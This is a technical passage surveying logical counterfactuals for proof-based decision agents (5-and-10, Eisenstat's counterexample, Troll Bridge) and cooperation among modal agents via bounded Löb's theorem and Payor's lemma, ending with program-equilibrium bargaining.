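Fallenstein had already proposed a definition that sometimes gives no answer, so that an observer would know when not to trust it. Under this definition, action i *leads to* outcome j if PA proves aᵢ → oⱼ and does not prove ¬aᵢ. The second condition excludes implications that are provable only because PA proves that the agent does not take the action.

The definition can fail to give an answer in two ways. The first occurs in the 5-and-10 problem if modal UDT considers the $10 bill first. PA then proves that the agent does not take the $5 bill, so the definition does not determine what taking it would have paid, although any observer can see that the answer is $5.

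The answer can also be ambiguous, as with the switch that turns on a light only if PA is consistent. Modal UDT presses it at worlds 0 and 2, but the light stays off at world 0 and comes on at world 2. PA therefore cannot prove that pressing leads to either outcome.

Fallenstein calls a problem *fully informative* for an agent if every action leads to some outcome in this sense. On such a problem, modal UDT always takes an action that leads to the best outcome that any action leads to. Suppose this outcome is j, and action i leads to it. The search cannot stop at an outcome better than j, because the action it found would then lead to that outcome. It must stop by the time it considers action i and outcome j.

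Fallenstein's test case is fully informative. PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome and that action 2 leads to the middle one. It can't prove that the agent avoids action 1, because it can't refute □⊥, or that the agent avoids action 2, because the agent takes it. The check therefore finds nothing wrong, and modal UDT's choice is optimal by this definition.

A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* suggested allowing any true formula φ without variables as an extra premise. Action i would then lead to outcome j if, for some such φ, PA proves φ → (aᵢ → oⱼ) but not φ → ¬aᵢ. This solves the switch example, because taking φ to be ¬□⊥ excludes world 0, so pressing leads to the light coming on.

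The suggestion does not help with the test case, where the agent takes action 1 only at world 0, because no choice of φ gives the best outcome. If φ is true at world 0, the only outcome PA can prove for action 1 is still the worst. If φ is false there, φ rules out action 1.

### Comparison with causal counterfactuals

We can also compare the properties of provable implication with those of counterfactuals in Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which describes a situation by a system of equations, one for each variable. To find out what would have happened if X had had the value x, we replace X's equation with X = x and solve the system again. We write Y_x for the resulting value of another variable Y. In 1998 David Galles and Pearl gave three axioms for such counterfactuals. A natural translation replaces "Y_x = y" with □(x → y), where x and y are now sentences.

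| Axiom | In a causal model | For provable implication |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | X_x = x | □(x → x) |
| Composition | If W_x = w, then Y_xw = y exactly when Y_x = y | □(x → w) → (□(x ∧ w → y) ↔ □(x → y)) |
| Reversibility | If Y_xw = y and W_xy = w, then Y_x = y | □(x ∧ w → y) ∧ □(x ∧ y → w) → □(x → y) |

Effectiveness holds because x → x is a tautology. Composition holds because the formula is a tautology if we remove all the boxes, and Generalisation and Distribution let us put them back.

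Reversibility fails in general. Let x be ⊤, and let y and w both be □⊥. Then y and w imply each other, so both conditions are met, but the conclusion would require PA to prove □⊥. For example, "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" and "PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot" are both equivalent to □⊥. PA proves that if either agent cooperates, the other does too, but in fact neither does.

This failure may not matter much. In a causal model, reversibility only adds something new when variables influence each other in a loop, and Galles and Pearl assume that the equations have exactly one solution. If y copies w and w copies y, there are two solutions, and reversibility fails for causal counterfactuals as well. For provable implication, reversibility holds whenever PA proves that x implies at least one of y and w.

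A more important difference is that a causal intervention replaces an equation, while a supposition in a proof only adds a premise. If PA proves x → y, it also proves x ∧ z → y for every z. A causal counterfactual, however, can become false when a condition is added. Pressing a switch may turn on a light, but not if someone has cut the wire. A causal model represents the cut by replacing the equation that connects the switch to the light. A proof keeps that equation, so adding a premise that conflicts with it produces a contradiction, from which everything follows.

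### Does the dependence have a direction?

Ordinary causation runs in one direction. Pressing the switch turns on the light, but turning on the light by other means doesn't make anyone press the switch. Provable implication has no such direction. If the light's equation is o ↔ a, where o means the light is on and a means the agent presses the switch, PA proves o → a as well as a → o. Even when PA proves a → o but not o → a, it also proves ¬o → ¬a, "if the light stays off, the agent does not press".

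In cousin_it's approach, the direction of dependence comes only from the agent, which reasons from its action to the outcome. This is convenient when two copies of a program face each other, because each can treat the other's action as depending on its own, and we don't have to decide which copy's action causes the other's.

But the lack of direction also allows an agent to reason from its action back to the *reasons* for that action. Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* isolates this problem with a very simple agent:

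```
World():
    if Agent() = 1 then
        if PA is consistent then return 10
        else return 0
    else return 5

Agent():
    if PA proves "Agent() = 1 → World() = 10" then return 1
    else return 2
```

This is Slepnev's equation with 10 as the wanted outcome. Let a mean that the agent takes action 1. Then a ↔ □(a → ¬□⊥), and replacing a with ⊤ inside the outer box gives □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, while any agent that takes action 1 gets 10. Yet PA proves that if this agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

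1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1. Then its search succeeded, so PA proves that taking action 1 leads to 10.
2. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that World returns 10, which happens only if PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. World therefore returns 0.

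Eisenstat calls the first step "causally backwards". The proof search causes the action, but the argument infers the success of the search from the action. In a causal model, intervening on the action would cut its connection to the search, so we could change the action without changing the search. Eisenstat notes that we do not yet have a good counterpart of this operation in logic.

*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* represents statements as the nodes of a graph and connects two statements if a single inference step turns one into an equivalent form of the other. A proof is a path through the graph. To suppose that a statement has a different truth value, we have to cut out a set of statements that together block every proof. Cutting out only the statement itself is not enough, because the same proofs can go through its double negation. The post gives no rule for choosing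 this set, and its proposal remains unfinished.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss a decision theory based on graphical models and another based on proof search. They use "counterpossible" to mean a counterfactual whose supposition is logically impossible. They argue that agents embedded in their environment need a theory of counterpossibles to make good decisions.

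### What if π were 3?

Abram Demski objected to the name "logical causality" because it suggests an ability to answer any mathematical "what if" question, such as "What if π = 3?". The formula □(a → o) only deals with suppositions about what an agent does.

PA can refute the claim that π equals 3, once we express it in the language of arithmetic. It therefore proves "if π equals 3, then S" for every statement S, and also for the negation of S. A statement about an agent's action can avoid this problem, unlike a false statement about π, because the agent's own proof searches may keep PA from refuting it.

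True statements cause difficulties too, because provable implication doesn't show which mathematical facts depend on which. PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2 implies 2 + 2 = 4, but it also proves the converse, and that either equation implies any other theorem, however unrelated.

This objection shows that provable implication is not a general theory of logical dependence, but it does not affect Slepnev's intended use, which was making decisions. People still seem able to reason about some impossible suppositions. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* gives the example of naive set theory, in which mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently until Russell's paradox showed that its axioms were inconsistent.

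### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents Eisenstat's results as a story. An agent wants to cross a river. It can go through the stream, for a payoff of 0, or use a bridge, for a payoff of 10. If the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge and the payoff will be −10.

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. This is Eisenstat's example with different payoffs. Modal UDT crosses only at world 0, so PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent takes the stream.

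Demski does not criticise the agent's decision to stay off the bridge, which makes sense because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent seems wrong to be *certain* that the bridge would blow up, and to reason as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing.

The decision itself looks wrong when the agent can weigh risks. Suppose that the agent assigns probabilities to statements, with probability 0 for anything its logic refutes. It follows a version of the chicken rule, taking any action that has probability 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. If the expected payoffs are equal, it does not cross. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0. The agent can then reason as follows:

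1. Suppose that the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of whatever its logic proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream. It can't have crossed for the higher expected payoff.
3. It must therefore have crossed because crossing had probability 0, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
4. Hence, if the logic proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves it.

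The agent therefore takes the stream, however small the loss from the explosion. It would give up a payoff of 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001, because it is sure that the explosion would happen.

Occasionally crossing at random need not teach an agent that the bridge is safe, because the troll can count random exploration as a dumb reason too, and the argument then still holds. Demski also describes, without giving the proof, an agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves as it finds more proofs. This agent may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

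By contrast, an agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough. If it does not cross, the cause is its initial expectations or bad experiences, not a proof that made the result inevitable.

Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard example in decision theory in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by treating it as evidence, like an observation. Smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so the theory appears to recommend not smoking. Similarly, an agent that relies on provable implication adds "I cross" to its premises and concludes that its logic is inconsistent.

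All of Demski's examples use some version of the chicken rule, but dropping the rule lets spurious proofs return. Benson-Tilsen showed that for one class of simple agents, nothing else guarantees optimal behaviour. Demski suggests that we may need a completely different way to reject spurious proofs, or may have to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard.

### Is the agent's reasoning really wrong?

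Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* find the agent's reasoning sensible. One argues roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent, which means that its logic is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up.

Demski replies with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player rejects the move, reasoning that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would fail to complete the checkmate. This is a mistake, because the player is imagining the move to find out whether it is good, and so should not begin by assuming that only a poor player would make it.

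The commenter pressed this point, and Demski conceded part of it. A player whose last few moves were poor can reasonably expect more poor moves and plan for them. The reasoning becomes circular only if the move looks bad *because* the player expects to play badly after making it. Demski allowed that the agent that acts only on proofs might be closer to the sensible case, since it would never take a risk unless something had gone wrong with its logic. This reason does not apply to the agent that can weigh risks.

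Another commenter argues that the agent's conclusion is correct for an observer but not for the agent. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But while the agent is still deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause. On this view, provable implication correctly describes what an action would be evidence of, but an agent that uses it to choose an action mistakes that evidence for the action's effects.

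The post also drew a technical objection because it applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The numbered argument above avoids this by applying the theorem only after dropping both suppositions.

Another proposal lets the agent stop thinking when it notices that a line of thought is likely to be harmful. Demski answers that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable.

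According to Demski, the main question is whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think that it controls the consistency of PA. If we accept that it does, the troll's behaviour is unfair and the agent's reasoning is sound. But we must also accept that a fact about arithmetic, which is the same for every agent, would have been different if this agent had crossed the bridge. That is hard to accept from an account meant to tell us what depends on the agent and what does not.

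### Other accounts of logical counterfactuals

One alternative considers the length of proofs as well as whether they exist. At a workshop in 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than φ → ¬ψ, then ψ would have been true if φ had been. This would explain why a spurious implication seems wrong, since its proof is longer because it must first show that φ is false. The participants called the conjecture the "trolljecture" because it looked obviously false but they could not find a good counterexample.

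Eisenstat's example was the counterexample they had been looking for. PA proves that taking action 1 leads to 0 and has no proof that it leads to 10, so the conjecture gives the wrong answer. Eisenstat also gives a version in which the agent searches only proofs up to length n, which makes both implications provable. The length of the proof that action 1 leads to 0 grows only with the logarithm of n. A proof that it leads to 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

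*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the idea by adding what we know to the premises, even if this makes them inconsistent. In Eisenstat's example, we reason from both "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1". We can then prove in a few steps that World returns 10, while proving the opposite requires Gödel's second theorem and takes longer. The revised method therefore favours the intuitive answer. An update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

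*Counterfactual Induction* builds comparisons of proof length into a variant of logical induction. It gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but only by replacing probability distributions with a more general kind of "valuation". Precise definitions alone do not resolve Eisenstat's objection that the shorter proof can be the one that uses backwards reasoning.

Other writers question whether we should suppose a different action while keeping the source code the same. *decisions with non logical counterfactuals request for input* traces the 5-and-10 problem to the use of "I" for both the real agent and the imagined one in the question "what would happen if I took this action?" In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor argues that no account of logical counterfactuals can be fully satisfactory, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches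 a contradiction.

One of Taylor's alternatives is "policy-dependent source code", in which supposing a different action also means supposing different code. This keeps the imagined world coherent and brings us back towards physical counterfactuals, in which another program replaces the agent and we have to decide what else changes with the code. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* points out that in Newcomb's problem, changing the agent's decision means changing its past self, and therefore the predictor too, although we normally treat the predictor as part of the environment.

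Taylor's other alternative, "counterfactual nonrealism", does not rely on such facts about what would have happened. In the discussion of *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor agrees that this view probably needs some form of playing chicken, so Troll Bridge is a problem for it.

Demski later defended evidential decision theory's way of evaluating actions. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations, someone can offer it a series of bets on which it is certain to lose. Demski concludes that the two should be equal, but still regards Troll Bridge as a real problem.

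In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski proposes that agents should learn their counterfactual expectations from experience instead of deducing them. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely could then expect 10 from crossing, even if its logic implies that crossing yields −10. A commenter objected that such an agent ignores conclusive evidence. Demski accepts this because an agent whose expectations always follow provable implication will refuse to cross.

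## Replacing the ideal prover with one of limited resources

The agents so far depend on an oracle, because no computer can check infinitely many proofs to confirm that none of them works. Without an oracle, FairBot's search against DefectBot never ends, so it never defects. According to MIRI, some readers objected to the oracle and doubted that every result would still hold for programs that have to finish their calculations.

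The obvious repair is to limit the length of the proofs:

```
FairBot_k(X):
    if PA has a proof of "X(FairBot_k) = C"
       with at most k characters then return C
    else return D
```

Critch, Dennis and Russell call this program DUPOC. There are finitely many strings of at most k characters, so the program can check them all and always halts. It is unexploitable for every k, for the same reason that FairBot is.

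However, a small k makes FairBot_k defect against almost everyone. FairBot_10 defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof about CooperateBot's code fits into 10 characters. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be more than enough to prove that DefectBot always defects. A proof that CooperateBot always cooperates should also fit within that limit.

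Two copies of FairBot_k seem bound to run out of budget and defect. To prove that the other copy cooperates, each apparently has to show that the other finds a proof of at most k characters. The natural way to show this is to write out that proof and check it, but a text of k characters can't contain both another text of the same length and the checking. Working up from smaller budgets doesn't help either, because FairBot_k reasons about FairBot_k and not about a version with a smaller k. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't settle whether they cooperate, because it guarantees that a proof exists without limiting its length.

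### Löb's theorem with a budget

□⟨n⟩φ means that PA has a proof of φ with at most n characters. No analogue of Löb's theorem can hold for a single fixed n, because PA proves □⟨n⟩A → A for every sentence A. If A has a proof of at most n characters, PA proves A and therefore the implication. If it has none, PA refutes □⟨n⟩A by checking the finitely many strings of at most n characters, and the implication again follows.

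Critch therefore works with a formula p(k) that contains a variable k, and requires one proof that covers all large values of k. Let f be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds every multiple of log k. The *parametric bounded Löb theorem* says:

If PA ⊢ "for all k > k₁, □⟨f(k)⟩p(k) → p(k)" for some k₁, then PA ⊢ "for all k > k₂, p(k)" for some k₂.

This version assumes that PA can verify a proof of n characters in at most e·n characters, for some constant e. The general theorem allows other bounds on the length of verification and requires f to grow fast enough to accommodate them. Critch (2019) later published the result as a journal article, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*.

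The logarithm appears because the number k has about log k digits, so a proof needs that many characters to mention it. The condition has to hold for *every* multiple of log k, but the definition in Critch and colleagues requires it only for some multiple. To see why this is too weak, let p(k) be the false statement "k ≠ k". If f(k) is a small enough fraction of log k, any proof of at most f(k) characters is too short to state p(k). PA can prove this, so the theorem's assumption holds, but its conclusion is false.

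The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths. Write O(log k) for "at most some constant multiple of log k". The three facts about the box become:

- **Generalisation.** If a single proof shows that A(k) holds for all k, then PA proves □⟨O(log k)⟩A(k) for all k, because we only have to insert the digits of k into that proof.
- **Distribution.** A proof of A → B and a proof of A give a proof of B whose length is the sum of theirs plus O(log k).
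- **Iteration.** □⟨n⟩A implies that □⟨n⟩A itself has a proof of at most e·n + O(log k) characters.

Let g(k) be a smaller budget, f(k) divided by 2(e + 1) and rounded down. By the diagonal lemma there is a formula ψ(k) such that PA proves, for all k,

ψ(k) ↔ (□⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k) → p(k)).

Leaving out the k in ψ(k), p(k), f(k) and g(k), we can prove each of these lines in PA for all large k:

1. □⟨g⟩ψ → □⟨g + O(log k)⟩(□⟨g⟩ψ → p), from the equivalence for ψ.
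2. □⟨g⟩ψ → □⟨e·g + O(log k)⟩□⟨g⟩ψ, by Iteration.
3. □⟨g⟩ψ → □⟨(e + 1)·g + O(log k)⟩p, from lines 1 and 2 by Distribution.
4. □⟨g⟩ψ → □⟨f⟩p, because (e + 1)·g is at most half of f, and the other half eventually exceeds the O(log k).
5. □⟨g⟩ψ → p, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. ψ, because line 5 is the right-hand side of its equivalence.
7. □⟨g⟩ψ, because lines 1 to 6 are a single proof for all large k. For any particular k, the proof of ψ therefore needs only O(log k) characters, which is eventually less than g.
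8. p, from lines 5 and 7.

The proof never writes out either program's search. Its length for a particular k grows only with the number of digits in k, so it fits easily into a large budget.

In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch explains that he could not simply cite Pavel Pudlák's earlier work on consistency statements for proofs of limited length, because the agents' code often refers to the lengths of proofs about the agents themselves. Most of the work went into handling these references.

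To apply the theorem to two copies of FairBot_k, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) be k. The code ensures that □⟨k⟩p(k) → p(k) for every k, so the two copies cooperate for all k above some threshold. For two differently written versions, let p(k) be "both programs cooperate" and let f(k) be k/2. If p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters, a few more lines prove that each program cooperates. The longer proof still fits into k characters, so both programs cooperate.

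The theorem also settles a disputed case. DIMCID_k defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues list mutual cooperation as its outcome against CooperateBot, which is wrong both for an agent with an oracle and for DIMCID_k when k is large. If some proof of at most k/2 characters shows that DIMCID_k defects, a few more lines prove that its cooperation would imply anything, including CooperateBot's defection. DIMCID_k would find this longer proof and defect, so the theorem applies and proves that DIMCID_k defects.

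### Which opponents a bounded agent cooperates with

A fixed budget can make an agent defect just because its opponent's code is long. Suppose FairBot_k meets FairBot_n, where n has more than k digits and is written out in full. The statement that this opponent cooperates is itself longer than k characters, so FairBot_k cannot prove it within its budget and defects.

Critch therefore lets the budget grow with the opponent's code, from k to k + G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of that code and G is an increasing function. An agent A_k is *G-fair* if PA proves that it cooperates with any opponent whenever there is a proof within this budget that the opponent cooperates with A_k. If A_k and B_k are both G-fair, and G grows fast enough, there is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above r. If verifying a proof takes at most a constant multiple of its length,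 G only has to grow faster than every linear function. The two agents may have different code and different budgets.

G-fairness requires an agent to cooperate under certain conditions but never requires it to defect, so a G-fair agent can be exploitable, as CooperateBot is. A FairBot with the larger budget is both G-fair and unexploitable.

Unlike FairBot with an oracle, a bounded FairBot can also defect against an opponent that provably cooperates, if the opponent's code is so tangled that every proof of its cooperation is too long. Critch and colleagues point out that bounded FairBots therefore reward cooperation that is easy to verify, and reward agents that reward such cooperation. They leave open under what conditions a population containing bounded FairBots would evolve until all its members are G-fair.

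### How large the budget must be and what the search costs

The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Critch and colleagues use k = 10¹² in one of their exercises, but they don't prove that this is large enough. They propose extending the theorem to a version of GL that tracks proof lengths. The Haskell program that calculates how modal agents act could then also report how large a budget each agent needs.

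Trying all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in k. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of length 100. Oesterheld has argued that simulating the opponent is more efficient. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs begin with the proof that they cooperate with each other, they find it in a fraction of a second.

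This shortcut depends on how the programmers have written the two agents, because that determines the details of the proof. If each agent has to start with a proof about the other's exact code, the programmers need some of the advance agreement that makes CliqueBot fragile. The shortcut also speeds up only cooperation, since against DefectBot, FairBot_k still has to check every string of up to k characters before it can defect.

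A practical agent would use a search that stops much earlier. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* suggests allowing any prover that always halts and never reports a false statement as proved. FairBot remains unexploitable with such a prover, however weak. But to cooperate with another FairBot, the prover must be able to find Löbian proofs, and the commenter suggests having it look for references to itself in the statement it is trying to prove.

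In 2022, Critch and colleagues posed the problem of building such an agent in HOL or Coq, two systems for writing proofs that a computer can check. They conjectured that two bounded FairBots written this way would cooperate and halt on an ordinary home computer. They also asked how much the two programs could differ before this stopped working.

### Tests that depend on a failed search

The bounded theorem shows that certain proofs exist and are short. Many results about modal agents also depend on the absence of certain proofs, and these results are harder to extend to bounded provers. In a note added in 2021, Barasz and colleagues say that bounded versions of their results "have yet to be proved".

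PA cannot prove that a FairBot with an oracle defects against DefectBot, because it would have to prove its own consistency. It can prove that FairBot_k defects, because FairBot_k's limited search is a finite calculation, and PA can prove the result of any finite calculation. But the most direct proof records the whole search, so its length is exponential in k. Whether another agent finds a proof that FairBot_k defects therefore depends on whether the shortest such proof fits within that agent's budget. This is why the game between a bounded FairBot and CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, remains open, although a four-line table settles it for agents with an oracle.

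PrudentBot has to pass a test of this kind, since it cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues list the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem, but add that current methods might be enough to design one. The bounded theorem does seem to be enough if PrudentBot_k searches for the opponent's cooperation in PA and for its defection against DefectBot in PA+1, with a limit of k characters each time:

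1. A single proof in PA+1 shows that PrudentBot_k defects against DefectBot for every k, because PrudentBot_k would cooperate only if PA proved something false about DefectBot.
2. For a particular k, this proof needs only O(log k) characters. PA can verify this, so PA proves that PrudentBot_k passes its own DefectBot test for all large k.
3. What remains of PrudentBot_k's rule is FairBot_k's rule. By the bounded theorem, two copies of PrudentBot_k cooperate for all large k.

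The same argument shows that PrudentBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k. PrudentBot_k still defects against CooperateBot, because PA+1 has no proof of any length that CooperateBot defects.

PA can also replace PA+1 in the second search if that search has a budget exponential in k. PA can then prove that PrudentBot_k passes its own test without assuming that PA is consistent. If the search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, a record of the failed search is the proof the test requires. If it succeeds, PA is inconsistent, and a proof of any other statement is only slightly longer. However, checking all strings up to an exponential length would take doubly exponential time, so using PA+1 takes far less computation.

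### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. *Payor's lemma* says:

If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the formula by reading x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x says that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's assumption is that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. PA proves each of these lines:

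1. x → (□x → x), which is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by Generalisation and Distribution.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by Generalisation.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

The proof of Löb's theorem needs the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence that refers to its own provability, and it also uses Iteration. Because the proof of Payor's lemma needs neither, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that Payor's lemma holds in every normal modal logic, i.e. every modal logic with Generalisation and Distribution. This makes it a candidate for agents that use probabilities in place of proofs.

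In GL itself, Payor's lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem. By Löb's axiom, □(□x → x) implies □x, and line 2 gives the converse, so the two formulas are equivalent. The lemma's assumption therefore reduces to □x → x, which is the assumption of Löb's theorem.

The corresponding rule for an agent, A ↔ □(□A → B), is also equivalent to FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B, where A means "I cooperate" and B means "my opponent cooperates".

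The new form matters when Löb's theorem is not available. Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that the equivalence between the two conditions depends on Löb's theorem, so it need not hold when the box stands for something other than provability.

Payor's lemma is also easier to adapt to limited proofs. Suppose that PA proves, for all large k,

□⟨a(k)⟩(□⟨b(k)⟩p(k) → p(k)) → p(k).

Line 2 of the proof turns a proof of p(k) into a proof of the implication with only O(log k) more characters. Line 4 needs a proof of length O(log k). So if a(k) − b(k) eventually exceeds every multiple of log k, PA proves p(k) for all large k. The argument does not have to allow for the length of verifying one proof inside another, as the bounded version of Löb's theorem does. In the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch states a similar result with one long and one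 short proof limit, but says he has not yet written out the calculations precisely.

### Groups that verify their own trustworthiness

Critch's February 2023 post applies the lemma to groups. Take three agents, and let A, B and C be the statements that the first, second and third cooperate. Let E be A ∧ B ∧ C, "everyone cooperates". Each agent has its own proof system, which contains PA, and □_E φ means that all three systems prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □_E E → E, which means that if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does.

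If all three systems prove □_E E → E, all three agents cooperate. This gives □_E(□_E E → E) → E, and E follows by Payor's lemma. According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, this argument takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The difference is smaller if we assume Löb's theorem.

In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor gives a version in which each agent considers only the effect of its own provable cooperation:

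□(□A → B ∧ C) → A

□(□B → A ∧ C) → B

□(□C → A ∧ B) → C

The proof reduces the group one member at a time. If we assume □C, the first two agents need only consider each other, and the same method shows that they cooperate. So □C → A ∧ B is provable without the assumption. This is what the third agent is looking for, so it cooperates, and then the other two do too. Payor also describes a group whose members all cooperate if they can prove that a shared mechanism or leader will act. This simplifies the reasoning, but it lets the group be manipulated if the mechanism does not verify reliably.

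Payor had hoped to get beyond Löb's theorem, but admits that the core of these constructions resembles it. One of them yields a proof of the theorem.

A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* objected to the group's rule because the implication □_E E → E is also true if no proof of E exists. The agents would therefore cooperate if they could prove that there is no such proof, which looks self-destructive. The reply was that, by Löb's theorem, they can never prove this, since proving any sentence unprovable would amount to proving consistency.

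With limited proofs, this reply is no longer enough, because PA *can* prove that a sentence has no proof up to a given length. Another comment on the post proposes an agent that searches for longer and longer proofs up to a limit. At length i, it looks for a proof that if the agent's own cooperation has a proof of length i + c, for some constant c, then the opponent cooperates. The extra c characters are meant to be enough to turn the proof it has found into a proof that it cooperates. The "if" condition is then true whenever the agent cooperates, so the opponent cooperates too. However, if verifying a proof takes a multiple of its length, as in Critch's theorem, c can't be constant and has to grow with i.

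### Checking cooperation world by world

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, posted on 9 March 2026, uses possible worlds to argue that Payor's condition is closer to how people think about an opponent. Let two agents follow A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A), and suppose that the first defects at some world. Then □A → B must be false at a lower world, so □A is true there and the second agent defects. By the same reasoning, □B is true and the first agent defects at some world lower still. But □A was true at the world above, so the first agent must cooperate here, which is a contradiction. The first agent therefore cooperates at every world.

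The argument goes only two worlds down, which corresponds to imagining an opponent who imagines you. The post's author needed four worlds for the usual proof with FairBot's original rule. The shorter argument also works if there is an infinite descending sequence of worlds, which GL excludes. In the comments, the author suggests that we may need GL only to show that the two rules are equivalent, and that a weaker logic may then suffice to work out the games.

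The discussion also produced SharkBot, an agent meant to defect against CooperateBot. If P means that SharkBot cooperates and Q that its opponent does, its rule is

P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ ¬□(□¬P ∧ Q).

The first part is Payor's condition. The second makes SharkBot defect if PA proves that the opponent cooperates even though SharkBot provably defects. The commenter who proposed SharkBot expected it to cooperate with itself and with FairBot. Solving the equations gives a different result:

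| Opponent | Solution for P | SharkBot | Opponent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊥ | D | C |
| FairBot | ¬□□⊥ | C | D |
| SharkBot | ⊥ | D | D |

SharkBot cooperates with FairBot, but PA cannot prove this, so FairBot defects and gets 3 while SharkBot gets 0. The second part of the rule requires that there be no proof, so SharkBot's cooperation no longer implies that it *provably* cooperates, and Payor's condition no longer protects SharkBot.

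Another commenter defends SharkBot as an agent with limited time. If its second search runs out of time, it cooperates, whereas an agent that needs a proof that its opponent would punish defection may defect just because it failed to find one.

Another proposal compares proof lengths directly. The agent finds the shortest proof that its cooperation leads the opponent to cooperate, then searches somewhat longer for a proof that it could defect and still get the opponent's cooperation. It cooperates only if this second search fails. The extra time is meant to help the agent detect a CooperateBot with complicated code. Because the search is limited, an opponent only has to show that the agent won't find a proof favouring defection up to a known length. The commenter who proposed this had not checked whether it works.

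## Extending the method to bargaining, chance and simulation

FairBot's rule works in any game where two players both prefer some deal to what they would get without one. Each program plays its part of the deal if PA proves that the other does, and otherwise plays the ordinary equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious deal is mutual cooperation, but there are many others if programs can use chance. Interviewed in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used so far, the first player gets 1.2 and the second 2.4, and both prefer this to the 1 they get from mutual defection. If both programs use FairBot's rule with this deal, neither player gains by changing programs.

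Proofs can enforce a deal that both players have written into their programs, but they don't determine which deal the players write. If one program accepts only the 60% deal and the other accepts only full cooperation, both defect. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* similarly argues that conditional commitments solve collective action problems but leave bargaining problems unsolved, because the players in those disagree about which good outcome to aim for.

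### Two ideas of a fair deal

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule for such disagreements in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Each agent decides which outcome it considers fair, then accepts any outcome that gives the opponent no more than the fair outcome would.

For example, suppose that X and Y can reach the payoffs (3, 2) or (2, 3), with X's payoff first, and that both get 0 if they don't agree. They can also mix these outcomes using shared random numbers. X considers (3, 2) fair, so it accepts any outcome that gives Y at most 2. Y considers (2, 3) fair, so it accepts any outcome that gives X at most 2. The best outcome acceptable to both is (2, 2), which they can reach by choosing (3, 2) and (2, 3) with probability 2/5 each and (0, 0) with probability 1/5.

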